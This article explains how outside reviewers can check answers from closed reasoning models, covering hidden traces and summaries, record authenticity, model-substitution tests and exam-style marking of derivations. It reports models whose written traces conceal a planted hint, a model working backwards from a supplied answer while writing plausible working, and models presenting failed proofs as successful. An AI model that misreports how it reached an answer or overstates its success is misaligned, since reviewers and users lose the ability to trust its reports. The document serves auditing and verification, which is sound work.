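# Checking the reasoning behind answers from closed language models

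## What an outside reviewer can ask about a closed model's answer

The developer of a closed language model lets people use it through an app or a programming interface but does not release its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are all closed. People ask them about tax, medicine, contracts and mathematics, and the reply usually looks like finished work. It contains an answer, a derivation (the argument or working that leads to the answer), often some citations, and sometimes a short account of the model's reasoning. An outside reviewer is a person or body that has to decide whether to rely on the reply and does not work for the developer, such as an auditor, a regulator, or an analyst at the firm that bought the service.

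Reviewing a closed model's answer resembles marking a student's worked solution. Like a marker, a reviewer can read the steps and give credit for the method as well as the result. A marker can also question the student if something looks odd. It is harder for a reviewer to check a model this way, because the model's reply to "how did you get this?" is more text from the same source, and there is no more reason to believe it than the first answer.

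### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The computer running the model performs a long series of multiplications and additions on the tokens so far, using the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one question to the next. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The computer picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The intermediate numbers in this calculation, called activations, are different for every text.

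A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long working text, called the full trace or chain of thought, before its answer. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude uses this text to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon what fails, and then draws on all of this for the final answer. The page's example is finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The working consists of three divisions with remainders 147, 21 and 0, which gives 21. The reply comes after the working and explains the method to the user.

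The trace can be far longer than the answer. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for the trace. In its sample usage record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning and the other 162 are the answer.

The trace affects the answer, since each new token depends on the tokens before it, and a different trace can lead to a different answer. But the trace is not a log of the computation, because activations produce its tokens in the same way as they produce the answer's, and something in the question can affect those activations without being mentioned in the trace.

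### Why developers hide the trace

In 2022, researchers found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised scores on mathematics benchmarks, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a post in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum. For a while, the model's steps appeared in the reply, where anyone could read them.

OpenAI introduced o1 on 12 September 2024. It had trained the model to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that successful outputs become more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The same post announced that users would see only a model-written summary of the reasoning, so they could no longer read the part of the output that produced the improvement.

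OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding the reasoning trace: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the trace. Monitoring would mean reading traces for signs that a model is, for example, manipulating a user. This works only if OpenAI doesn't train the model to make its traces follow content policies or please readers. Without that training, a trace may contain things OpenAI doesn't want customers to see, so OpenAI hides it. The argument is reasonable, but it keeps the trace informative only for OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI says it assumes the trace is faithful and legible. The company also acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

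Willison (2024) objected the same day in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. He complained that developers would pay for tokens they could not see, and called the policy "a big step backwards" for anyone who builds on these models. He took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training on the reasoning traces.

Other developers at first showed users their models' full reasoning traces. The Chinese company DeepSeek did so with R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic did so with Claude 3.7 Sonnet a month later. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) listed trust as the first benefit, because a visible thought process makes answers easier to understand and check. The post also listed three drawbacks: the raw text included wrong and half-baked thoughts, people could study it to find ways around the model's safeguards, and it might not represent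 what was going on inside the model.

By May 2025 Anthropic had changed course and begun summarizing long reasoning traces. The company told Axios that summaries would "preserve visibility for users while better securing our models" (*Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*, 2025). At first, according to Anthropic's Claude 4 announcement, only about 5% of traces were long enough to need condensing, and customers could ask the sales department for the raw text. Under its current documentation, users now never see the raw trace, whatever display setting they choose.

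Google made a similar change to Gemini 2.5 Pro and drew a louder protest, described in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*. Developers had used the trace to find where a task went wrong, and without it they had to guess. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic" and said that very few users of the Gemini app read the thoughts. But Google also granted, in a reply in the forum thread *Massive Regression*, that raw thoughts might one day become "a critical requirement of all AI systems".

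Preventing copying seems the most durable of the reasons given for withholding reasoning traces. Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller and cheaper one, on the outputs of a stronger one, and traces are unusually good material for it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on ways to make traces less useful for copying, notes that distilled models have matched and sometimes surpassed their teachers at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* adds a safety argument, which is that the copy can acquire the capabilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* is vaguer, saying only that users get summaries "for safety".

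Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, suggested to VentureBeat that OpenAI may also have hidden its models' reasoning traces because people would notice how incoherent they were. He said that DeepSeek's R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* that full disclosure of a model's reasoning builds trust and lets people diagnose errors, though they accept that it makes distillation easier. Asimov's Addendum notes that outsiders have no tool for assessing how faithful a summary is to the trace it replaces. This point is narrower, but it matters more to a reviewer.

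The copying argument is strong against publishing every trace to everyone. It is a good deal weaker against showing one trace to one reviewer. Anthropic describes distillation on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts, and somebody who has to judge a single answer needs only the trace behind that answer. (A reviewer who wants to test a model's habits across thousands of questions is in a more awkward position, since that request looks much more like the thing developers are trying to prevent.)

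### Four questions about one answer

How much a reviewer loses without the trace depends on what the reviewer wants to know. An invented example makes this easier to see. A firm had revenue of $210m in 2020, $240m in 2021 and $410m in 2025. A user gives a closed model these figures and asks for the compound annual growth rate from 2021 to 2025, meaning the constant yearly rate g that would take revenue from the first figure to the last. Four years separate the two, so 240 × (1 + g)^4 = 410, and

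g = (410/240)^(1/4) − 1 = 14.3%.

The model replies "14.3%", with a few lines of working. A reviewer can ask four separate things about this reply:

- Is the answer right?
- Is the derivation sound? That is, are its premises true and do its steps follow, whoever or whatever wrote it?
- Did the stated reasons produce the answer? The degree to which they did is their faithfulness.
- Is the record genuine? Did this model, given this input, return this text?

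People run these together all the time, usually by treating a convincing derivation as proof of all four.

A model can reach the right answer through an unsound derivation. Suppose its working starts from the 2020 figure and counts five years: (410/210)^(1/5) − 1. This gives 14.32%, which rounds to the same 14.3% as the correct calculation (14.33%). A reviewer who checks only the last line will pass it, while an exam marker would take marks off for the wrong base year. The marker's approach is better because if 2020 revenue had been $180m, the same working would have given 17.9%, although the right answer would still have been 14.3%.

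Errors of this kind are reasonable to expect, given how developers train reasoning models. VentureBeat reports that the reinforcement learning used for that generation of models checks only the final result, not the trace. It also reports experiments in which models learned to solve problems as well from false traces with correct results as from carefully prepared traces. Those findings concern the trace, which is a different text from the visible derivation, but neither text gives a reviewer grounds for inferring good steps from a good result.

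A derivation can also be sound without having produced the answer. Suppose the working is correct this time, but the user's message also includes the line "Finance already has this at 14.3%." The model may have taken the figure from that line and written the textbook formula around it, and the reply would look the same either way. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a real instance with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's researchers supplied the expected solution along with a problem and found, from a map of the model's internal computation, that it had worked backwards from that solution. A written trace does not reliably show which happened either. Anthropic's researchers see no specific reason why a trace must reflect the true reasoning process, and in tests on two models of early 2025, the traces disclosed the use of a planted hint only 25% and 39% of the time, according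 to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*.

A student who copies a neighbour's result and then writes valid working also gets full marks. The mismatch can be innocent. Kambhampati says that as a teacher he may solve a new problem after many false starts and then explain it in whatever way helps the class, so his explanation is good but doesn't describe how he found the answer. For the growth rate, a sound derivation is all the user needs. How the model reached its answer matters more to anyone who plans to trust it with the next hundred calculations, because copying from the prompt will fail as soon as the prompt is wrong. It also matters when the answer is a judgement, such as which of two loan applicants is the better risk. No derivation proves an answer of that kind, and the reviewer wants to know whether the model relied on the applicant's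 postcode while giving income as the reason.

Last, the reasons can be faithful while the record is not genuine. Suppose the model did compute the rate by the formula it gave, and added that it had not adjusted for inflation. If the analyst pastes the exchange into a memo but deletes that caveat, or puts a newer model's name at the top, the document is false even though the remaining reasons are real. A record can also mislead without anyone intending deceit. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs of Anthropic's coding tool to read the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature and no text. The full trace was there only in encrypted form, and Anthropic holds the key. Anyone who mistook the summary that the tool can display for the full trace would be wrong about what the record contains. The signature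 does allow a check of origin, but that check runs on the provider's side. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that the signature is used to verify that Claude generated a block when a user passes the block back.

A doubtful record affects some checks more than others. A reviewer can still confirm that the growth rate is 14.3% and that the formula is valid, even if a human typed both. But the reviewer can't test faithfulness without establishing that the events took place as recorded, because faithfulness is a claim about what a particular model did on a particular occasion.

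### What each level of access allows

Outside reviewers can have different levels of access to a closed model. Anyone can open the app, and a programmer with an account can use the programming interface to send many requests automatically and store the complete responses. Reading the full trace or working on the model's internals (its weights and activations) generally requires a special arrangement with the model's developer. Asimov's Addendum proposes matching access to need. Businesses that use models in critical applications would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to validate their methods, and regulators would be able to audit decision processes.

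Deeper access to the model helps mostly with checking faithfulness. It doesn't help a reviewer check the growth rate, which takes only a calculator, and it helps little with marking the visible derivation.

The deepest level is not necessarily the most useful. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that interpreting a model's internals does not yet reveal as much as reading its trace. Anthropic's researchers said their own method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. A person needed several hours to understand its results for a few tens of words, they said, whereas traces run to thousands of words.

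| Access | Is the answer right? | Is the derivation sound? | Did the stated reasons produce the answer? | Is the record genuine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App: visible answer, sometimes a reasoning summary | Yes, if the reviewer can calculate or look up the answer independently | Yes, for the steps on show | Barely: the reviewer can reword the question by hand and see what changes | Weak if the reviewer has only a screenshot or pasted text; better if the reviewer ran the exchange |
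| Programming interface: the same, plus settings, token counts and repeated runs | As with the app | As with the app, and over many answers | In part: the reviewer can remove or change one input at a time and compare many runs | Better: the reviewer can store whole responses, but relies on the provider for which model ran |
| Full trace | Adds nothing | Can expose steps and assumptions that the visible answer leaves out | Better: the trace may mention a shortcut or a hint, though silence proves little | Allows a comparison of summary and trace, if the provider supplies the right trace |
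| Internals: weights and activations | Adds nothing | Adds nothing | The most direct evidence, but partial and slow to obtain | The reviewer can run the same weights on the recorded input and see whether they plausibly yield the recorded text |

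## Collecting the record and confirming that it is genuine

A screenshot of the growth-rate answer is enough to check the arithmetic. For most other checks, a reviewer needs the response from the programming interface, which contains much more than the app displays. The interface returns some of this data only on request, so a user who ran the exchange on default settings may have permanently lost part of the record.

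### What a caller receives

The three large providers return encrypted reasoning instead of the full trace, usually with a summary if the caller asks for one. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an interface in which every reasoning step carries an encrypted signature. OpenAI includes encrypted reasoning by default when it isn't storing the conversation. Its interface reference page, *Create a model response*, lists many other fields.

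| Item | How the caller gets it | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning summary | On request from OpenAI, Google and, for recent models, Anthropic | Some of what the trace covered, if the summary is accurate |
| Encrypted or signed reasoning block | Anthropic and Google attach one to each reasoning step; OpenAI does so when it stores nothing | A reasoning step took place; only the provider can read it |
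| Count of reasoning tokens | OpenAI and Google report it separately; Anthropic includes it in the output total | The length of the trace |
| Tool calls and results | In the response, though OpenAI leaves out some results unless the caller requests them | What the model searched for, ran or fetched |
| Citation fields | OpenAI gives a web source's address, its title and the citation's position in the answer | Which source the model attached to which passage |
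| Token probabilities | From OpenAI, only with reasoning switched off | How close the model came to writing something else |
| Model name, response ID, time | In the response, with some differences between providers | Which model the provider says it ran, and when |

Tool calls deserve the most attention, because a reviewer can repeat them. Suppose the model worked out the growth rate by running a line of code. The record can then hold both the code and its output, and anybody can run the same line. Where the tool belongs to the customer, such as a query to the firm's own accounts database, the database server may have a log that neither the model nor the provider wrote. A file search at OpenAI can return the text it retrieved, with a relevance score between 0 and 1. But the caller has to request those results, and the same goes for code output and the list of sources behind a web search.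 (Whether a cited page supports the claim attached to it is a separate check.)

The count of reasoning tokens is cruder, since it gives only the length of the trace. Still, if the count is zero and the answer contains a long derivation, the model wrote that derivation without working anything out beforehand.

Token probabilities would help more if reviewers could get them. OpenAI's interface reports them as natural logarithms, so a value of −0.105 means a 90% chance that the model generates that token next, given the text so far. This is different from a 90% chance that the statement is true. Once a trace has arrived at 14.3%, the model will probably give that figure a probability near 100% in its answer, whether or not the trace was right. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to stop requesting token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. Reasoning is always on in GPT-6 Astra, so records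 from that model have none.

You can conclude little from a blank field. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced a fault in which three GPT-5 models returned empty summaries when callers asked for concise ones. On Google's forum, a user reported in *Batch Prediction* that batch jobs on one Gemini model lacked the count of reasoning tokens, although every response carried a reasoning signature. Comparing the fields will catch gaps like these. A signature without a count, or a count of several thousand tokens without a summary, points to a setting or a fault.

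A reviewer can skip much of this work with an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download. Anyone who runs one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, can read its full trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* nevertheless advises against showing the trace to end users, because it may contain harmful material or reveal confidential instructions. A customer of a service built on gpt-oss may therefore see no more than a ChatGPT customer does. A reviewer can still download the same weights, ask the same question and read the resulting trace. That trace will be new, however, and the one behind the original answer exists only if the service kept it.

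### How much a reasoning summary is worth

At Anthropic, a second model reads the trace and writes a shorter summary of it. The model that answers the question never receives this summary, so unlike the trace, it did not influence the answer. Someone checking the reasoning therefore has only the answer and the second model's description of the trace.

Any summariser has to leave things out, and the detail a reviewer most wants may be very short. "Finance has 14.3%, so go with that" is one line in what might be several pages of working, and a fair summary could easily omit it. This may be more of a problem when a caller asks for the response piece by piece, because Google then sends rolling summaries while the model is still reasoning. The summariser has to describe the early steps before anyone can know which of them will matter. It is also a second model, and can misdescribe what it read.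 Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that hidden reasoning is more detailed than the summaries providers show.

The sample response in OpenAI's guide shows how thin a summary can be. Asked "What is the capital of France?", the model answers in one sentence. In the summary, it calls the answer a well-known fact, considers adding a hint of the city's charm, and decides to be brief. Most of the summary is about tone, and the only reason given for "Paris" is that the fact is well known. The trace may or may not have contained more.

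Nobody outside the company can tell what a summary leaves out, but a reviewer can measure how much is missing by comparing the summary's length with the number of reasoning tokens in the usage record. If the record shows 12,000 reasoning tokens and the summary is 300 words, or roughly 400 tokens, the summary is about a thirtieth of the length of the trace.

In records of longer tasks, some of what looks like reasoning is a condensed message to the user. Several recent Claude models write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching. These updates aren't part of the reasoning, but when summaries are switched on, Anthropic's interface returns them in the same kind of block as summarised reasoning, so a reader cannot tell the two apart.

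Asking the model to write out its full reasoning in the reply does not solve the problem. Several Claude models may refuse, and the interface then labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". Even if a model complied, it would be producing new text rather than the original record of its reasoning.

Summaries are still worth keeping because they provide leads. If one mentions Finance's figure, the reviewer knows to remove that line from the prompt and rerun the question. The reviewer learns very little if a summary doesn't mention the figure.

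### Keeping a record that another person can repeat

A second reviewer should be able to put the same question to the same model under the same conditions, and then compare results. For the growth-rate question, the procedure would be:

1. Send the question through the programming interface. An app may add instructions, memories of earlier chats or search results that the user never sees.
2. Save the request exactly as sent. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), attached files, tool definitions and every setting. Reasoning effort matters, and so does OpenAI's "pro" mode, in which the model does more work on each answer.
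3. Switch on the optional output, such as summaries, search sources and code results.
4. Save the raw response before any software tidies it. Anthropic sometimes redacts reasoning for safety and returns it in a block of a different type, and code that keeps only the ordinary reasoning blocks will silently drop it.
5. Write down the date, the time, the response ID and the model name, using a dated version of the model if there is one.
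6. Send the same request again, perhaps 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Keep every response, including the odd ones.
7. Compute a hash of every file and give the hashes to somebody else.

The model name in a record may not show exactly which version was used. OpenAI's list of models includes dated snapshots such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, which identify one fixed version, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the default snapshot as "gpt-6-astra", with no date. If the company changed what runs under that name, two records made months apart would still show the same model name. OpenAI also announced 10 August 2026 as the shutdown date for two of its older chat models. After a model is shut down, nobody outside the company can repeat a test on it, so a reviewer who expects a dispute should collect the repeat runs early.

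The repeat runs are necessary because the computer picks each token partly at random. Callers could once reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. Requests to Anthropic's latest models now fail if they change it, and OpenAI tells developers to remove the setting when reasoning is on. A second reviewer therefore can't expect the same words and has to compare how often each answer comes up.

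Twenty runs are few enough to miss an occasional different answer. If a model gives a different answer with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1, that chance is 10% with one run, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. Even twenty identical answers are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a model that answers differently up to about 14% of the time. This hardly matters for a growth rate, since the reviewer can calculate the right answer. But in the earlier loan example, it would be worth reporting that a model picks the other applicant one time in eight.

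The hash in the last step is a short string computed from a file's contents. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. A hash stored only next to the file doesn't show that the file is unchanged, because whoever edits the file can compute a new hash. If a regulator, an opposing party or a public timestamping service also holds a copy of the hash, it can show that the file hasn't changed since the day they received it. It can't show that the conversation took place, because someone could invent a conversation and then hash the file.

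A record's encrypted blocks may hold personal or confidential details from the conversation, and the person publishing the record cannot read the blocks to check. It is safer to publish a copy without them and keep the original for the reviewer.

In 2025 Johannes Schmitt, a Swiss mathematician, reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem in algebraic geometry without human help, though the result had not yet been peer reviewed. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, his paper combines proofs from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, text from Claude, and formal proofs written with the help of two AI tools in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Schmitt tried to come close to full disclosure by labelling every paragraph as human-written or AI-written and linking the prompts and transcripts.

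A reader of Schmitt's paper can trace a paragraph back to the exchange it came from, which most published work with AI doesn't allow. The Decoder objects that such labelling takes a lot of time, and that the line between human and machine is blurry when a person writes the prompt and then selects and corrects the output. The second objection is more serious for a reviewer, because a transcript of the successful attempt does not show how many attempts failed, and someone who asks fifty times and publishes the best reply has done a good share of the work. Keeping all the runs, as in step 6, addresses this problem. Readers also have to take Schmitt's word that the labels are accurate. This is acceptable for the mathematics, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, but a claim that the machine managed alone can be trusted only if the record is complete and genuine.

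### Confirming that the provider returned this text

A saved response is an ordinary text file that anyone can edit. The interface offers little protection, because a caller can include earlier replies in a request, and OpenAI says these are "presumed to have been generated by the model". Someone could write the first three replies by hand, get a genuine fourth from the model, and present the whole conversation as the model's work.

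The easiest check is to compare the record with the provider's copy. OpenAI's *Cancel a response* includes a sample response with an ID and a creation time. If the customer let OpenAI store the conversation, the account holder can fetch the original response again while the reviewer watches. Customers with strict privacy settings have no stored copy.

Encrypted reasoning blocks allow another check. When a caller sends a block back, Anthropic verifies that Claude produced it. Anthropic's newest models also tie each block to the conversation before it, which helps protect against doctored prompts. If someone has since altered the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message, the block fails the check and the request can return an error.

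The check protects the final answer less well, because it covers what comes before a reasoning block and the answer comes after the last one. If an analyst deletes the sentence about inflation from the answer, the record should still pass. The check also doesn't verify every summary. If the interface returned a block with a blank summary, the check ignores any text that someone adds there later.

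A request can also succeed without showing that the record is genuine. Anthropic's interface drops a block without an error if the block goes to a model that can't read it, or if it was made by one of four recent models and arrives from an unrelated account. A reviewer using a separate account might therefore see the request succeed and wrongly conclude that the record is genuine. The test has to run in the account that made the record, with the original model. Deliberately altering an earlier message first helps confirm that the check fails when it should.

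Signed logs would be a better solution. The provider would compute a hash of the request, the complete response, the model name and the time, and sign it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key could verify the record offline, without an account or the provider's help. If each entry also contained the hash of the entry before it, a customer could not remove an exchange from the middle of the log without detection. This technology is old and costs almost nothing to run. By contrast, only Anthropic can interpret its existing signature, which doesn't cover the final answer.

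A signed log would settle disputes between a customer and a reviewer over what the provider sent, but both would still have to trust the provider about which model produced it.

### Confirming which model answered

A provider might run a different model from the one it names. It could save money by running a compressed version, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Companies that resell access to a model have the same incentive. An engineer may also load the wrong file by mistake.

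In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin treated this as a statistical question. The tester sends the same prompts to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several replies from each, and asks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The test needs a measure of how similar two replies are. One simple measure counts the positions at which they have the same token. The tester then computes

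score = (average similarity within the interface's replies) + (average similarity within the reference replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

If the two models are the same, replies from different sets resemble each other as much as replies from the same set do, and the score is close to zero. For example, if a prompt has only two possible replies, similarity can be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the reference model gives the first reply 70% of the time and the interface gives it 50% of the time, two reference replies match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two interface replies with probability 0.50, and a reference reply and an interface reply with probability 0.50. The score is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. To check whether such a score could be due to chance, the tester pools all the replies, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split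 scores at least as high.

With about ten replies per prompt, the method detected a typical alteration roughly three times in four. Gao, Liang and Guestrin then used it to test 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them gave replies that differed from those produced by the weights Meta had released.

That experiment was possible because Llama's weights are public, so the testers could run a reference copy themselves. The rank-based test that Zhu and colleagues published in 2025 is harder for a dishonest provider to notice and evade, but it also compares the service with a copy of the real model running on the tester's own machines. Testers can't run their own copy of a closed model, so their only reference is a set of replies from the developer's own interface. A reviewer can use these replies to test whether a reseller serves the same model as the developer, or whether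 the developer's service has changed since March. They can't show that the developer is running the model it claims to run, because both sets of replies come from the developer. The twenty repeat runs in a well-kept record can at least serve as reference samples later.

Partial substitution is also hard to catch. Suppose the provider sends only one request in ten to a cheaper model. Every difference in the probabilities shrinks to a tenth, and the score in the example, which depends on the squares of those differences, falls from 0.08 to 0.0008. Cai and colleagues concluded in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests based on text alone are weak against such subtle substitutions. They found that token probabilities give stronger evidence, but that interfaces often withhold them. OpenAI's interface now withholds them for its reasoning models.

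Another approach uses trusted hardware, meaning processors that can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner can't inspect or alter. The processor computes a hash of the software and weights loaded there, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. By checking the signature, a user can confirm that the reply came from a machine running that exact software with those weights. The method adds little to the running cost and keeps the weights secret, but the user has to trust the chipmaker and the physical security of the data centre. For a closed model, matching hashes from March and October show that the same file ran both times, but only the developer, or an auditor with access to the weights, can confirm that the file is the model the user was billed for.

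Cryptographic proofs of inference remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. With each reply, it supplies a proof that those weights produce this output from this input. The proof is quick to check but slow to generate. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that generating a proof for a model with 13 billion weights took just under 15 minutes. Running a model of that size normally takes seconds, and the leading closed models are probably much larger. Proof generation may well have become faster since then, but it would have to be far faster before a provider could attach a proof to every answer.

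Spot checks would give most of the benefit of a proof with a tiny fraction of the computation. A provider could commit to its weights and keep a signed log, and an auditor with access to the weights could recompute a random sample of the answers. If the provider had used the wrong model for 5% of the answers, and recomputing an answer always exposed the swap, then 60 checks would catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. In practice, the auditor has to allow some tolerance because results differ slightly between machines. The developer would also have to agree to give the auditor access.

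A proof of inference certifies the billions of multiplications inside the model, but it doesn't check the calculations in the model's answer. For example, a provider could sign the derivation that started from 2020 revenue and counted five years, run the model on sealed hardware and prove every step of its computation, and the derivation would still start from the wrong year.

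## Marking the derivation as one marks a student's work

Somebody has to read the working line by line to find an error such as a wrong starting year. Examiners read students' work this way, and much of their method also applies to a model's visible derivation.

### How examiners give credit for working

The exam board Pearson Edexcel uses three types of mark in its A-level mathematics papers. A student earns a method mark for "knowing a method and attempting to apply it". Examiners can give an accuracy mark for a correct result only if the student has earned the corresponding method mark. Independent marks are for correct results that don't depend on a method mark.

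The exam board's abbreviations determine how many marks a student loses for a mistake. Under "follow through", a student who makes an early mistake and then works correctly from the wrong value keeps the later marks. "Correct answer only" doesn't allow this. "Correct solution only" is stricter still, because the working must also be right.

Other boards have similar rules. The marking guidance for AQA's *Level 2 Certificate in Further Mathematics* (2024) gives the example of a student who shows no working and stops at 6x, an intermediate step in the mark scheme. The student gets the method mark but loses the accuracy mark. In Scotland, SQA requires markers to mark everything that follows an error, but they can give credit for the later work only if it is about as hard as the intended work. AQA tells teachers that a clumsy method, such as multiplying by repeated addition, can still earn credit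 if it could lead to a valid solution.

All of this assumes that the student did the work. JCQ (2025), which represents the main British exam boards, reminds schools that students must submit their own independent work. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* warns that learners can use AI tools to produce material that doesn't reflect their own understanding. A teacher who has doubts can look at earlier drafts and ask the student aloud why they divided by 240, or what they would do with monthly figures. Someone who copied the page will usually struggle to answer.

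### Three derivations under one scheme

A four-mark scheme for the growth-rate question could give one mark each for the starting value (240), the number of periods (four), the compound-growth formula and the arithmetic. Anyone who evaluates their own expression correctly gets the arithmetic mark, even if the expression is wrong.

| | Derivation A | Derivation B | Derivation C |
|---|---|---|---|
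| Working | (410/240)^(1/4) − 1 | (410/240)^(1/5) − 1 | (410/210)^(1/5) − 1 |
| Result | 14.3% | 11.3% | 14.3% |
| Starting value | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of periods | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Formula | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Verdict from the final number alone | Right | Wrong | Right |

B makes the common mistake of counting the five calendar years from 2021 to 2025 instead of the four periods of growth between them. C is the unsound working from the earlier example, which starts a year too soon. If you check only the final number, you pass C and fail B, although B has the better working.

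Including the extra year barely changes C's result because revenue rose 14.29% between 2020 and 2021, almost exactly the average rate over the next four years. Substituting the result back into the question exposes the error in B, since four years of growth at 11.3% would take $240m to only about $368m, well short of $410m. C's rate passes this check, so someone has to notice that the working uses the wrong year.

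An examiner might argue that five periods is correct for a calculation starting in 2020 and give C the second mark by follow through, which would put B and C level on three marks. Under the scheme above, C doesn't get that mark because it ignores the period stated in the question. Reasonable markers could disagree about this, so a reviewer should settle such points in the scheme before reading the model's answer, because a fluent derivation can make the base year it uses look natural.

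The total marks don't show whether a reviewer should use the answer. Three out of four is a decent score for a student, but a firm can't put 11.3% in its annual report. One false step makes a derivation unsound, however many marks the other steps earn. Partial credit is useful to the reviewer mainly because it shows where the fault is and how much of the work can be kept; in B, only one number needs to change.

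### How far a model resembles a student

Good working is evidence that a student understands the method, because it is hard to invent without that understanding. A student who copies 14.3% from a neighbour can't easily write a valid calculation for it without knowing how compound growth works, and a student who knows that had little reason to copy. A language model can write fluent working for an answer it reached in some other way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it worked backwards from a solution in the prompt. Full marks for derivation A therefore don't show that the model used that argument to reach its answer.

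Students can also misreport their own reasoning. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review of experiments on how people explain their own behaviour. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases think of a plausible reason why someone would make that choice and mistake it for a memory of their own reasoning.

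An oral exam is weak evidence of how a student found an earlier answer, but much better evidence of what the student can do now, because the examiner can ask something new. The same is true of a model. Asking it how it got an answer invites another plausible story, but asking it to repeat the work for 2019 to 2025 produces new working that a reviewer can mark.

A reviewer can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, because each new conversation can start with no memory of the last one. A student would remember the question and probably improve. The reviewer could ask the growth-rate question 300 times, with different figures each time, and count how often the working starts from the wrong year. The coincidence that protects C would disappear in nearly every run. If all 300 derivations were correct, the reviewer could say with 95% confidence that the model makes such errors on less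 than about 1% of questions of this kind.

Marking rules for students also assume that candidates may need encouragement to answer. SQA tells its markers to add up marks for what a student gets right and never to deduct any for errors, which encourages nervous students to write something down. Language models don't need this encouragement, and without a penalty for wrong answers, they have no reason to leave a question blank.

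### How experts have marked models' proofs

In a mathematical proof, unlike a growth rate calculation, the derivation is the whole answer, and marking it takes an expert. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) made one of the first careful attempts in *Proof or Bluff?*. They gave reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the country's best school mathematicians, within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times. The four markers had all been on their national olympiad teams or reached the last stage of selection. Two of them independently marked each solution out of seven points, using a scheme the markers had agreed beforehand.

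The best of the eleven models averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven scored 2.0 or less. Models of that generation did about as well as top human competitors in contests where only the final number counts. The markers recorded the first error in each solution. The most common type was faulty logic, such as an unjustified leap, and arithmetic was rarely the problem. Some models checked a few small cases and concluded that the pattern always held. OpenAI's o3-mini often called an essential step "trivial" instead of proving it.

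Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models nearly always presented their attempts as successful. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution.

Those scores are now out of date. OpenAI reports that one of its models scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the threshold for a gold medal. Experts have since moved on to marking models' work on research problems.

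In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published *First Proof*, a set of ten problems from their own research, and kept the solutions encrypted while others tried the problems. They set no formal marking scheme. OpenAI submitted proofs from an unreleased model, and for some problems people picked the best of a few attempts. The company thought six of the proofs were probably correct. Mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

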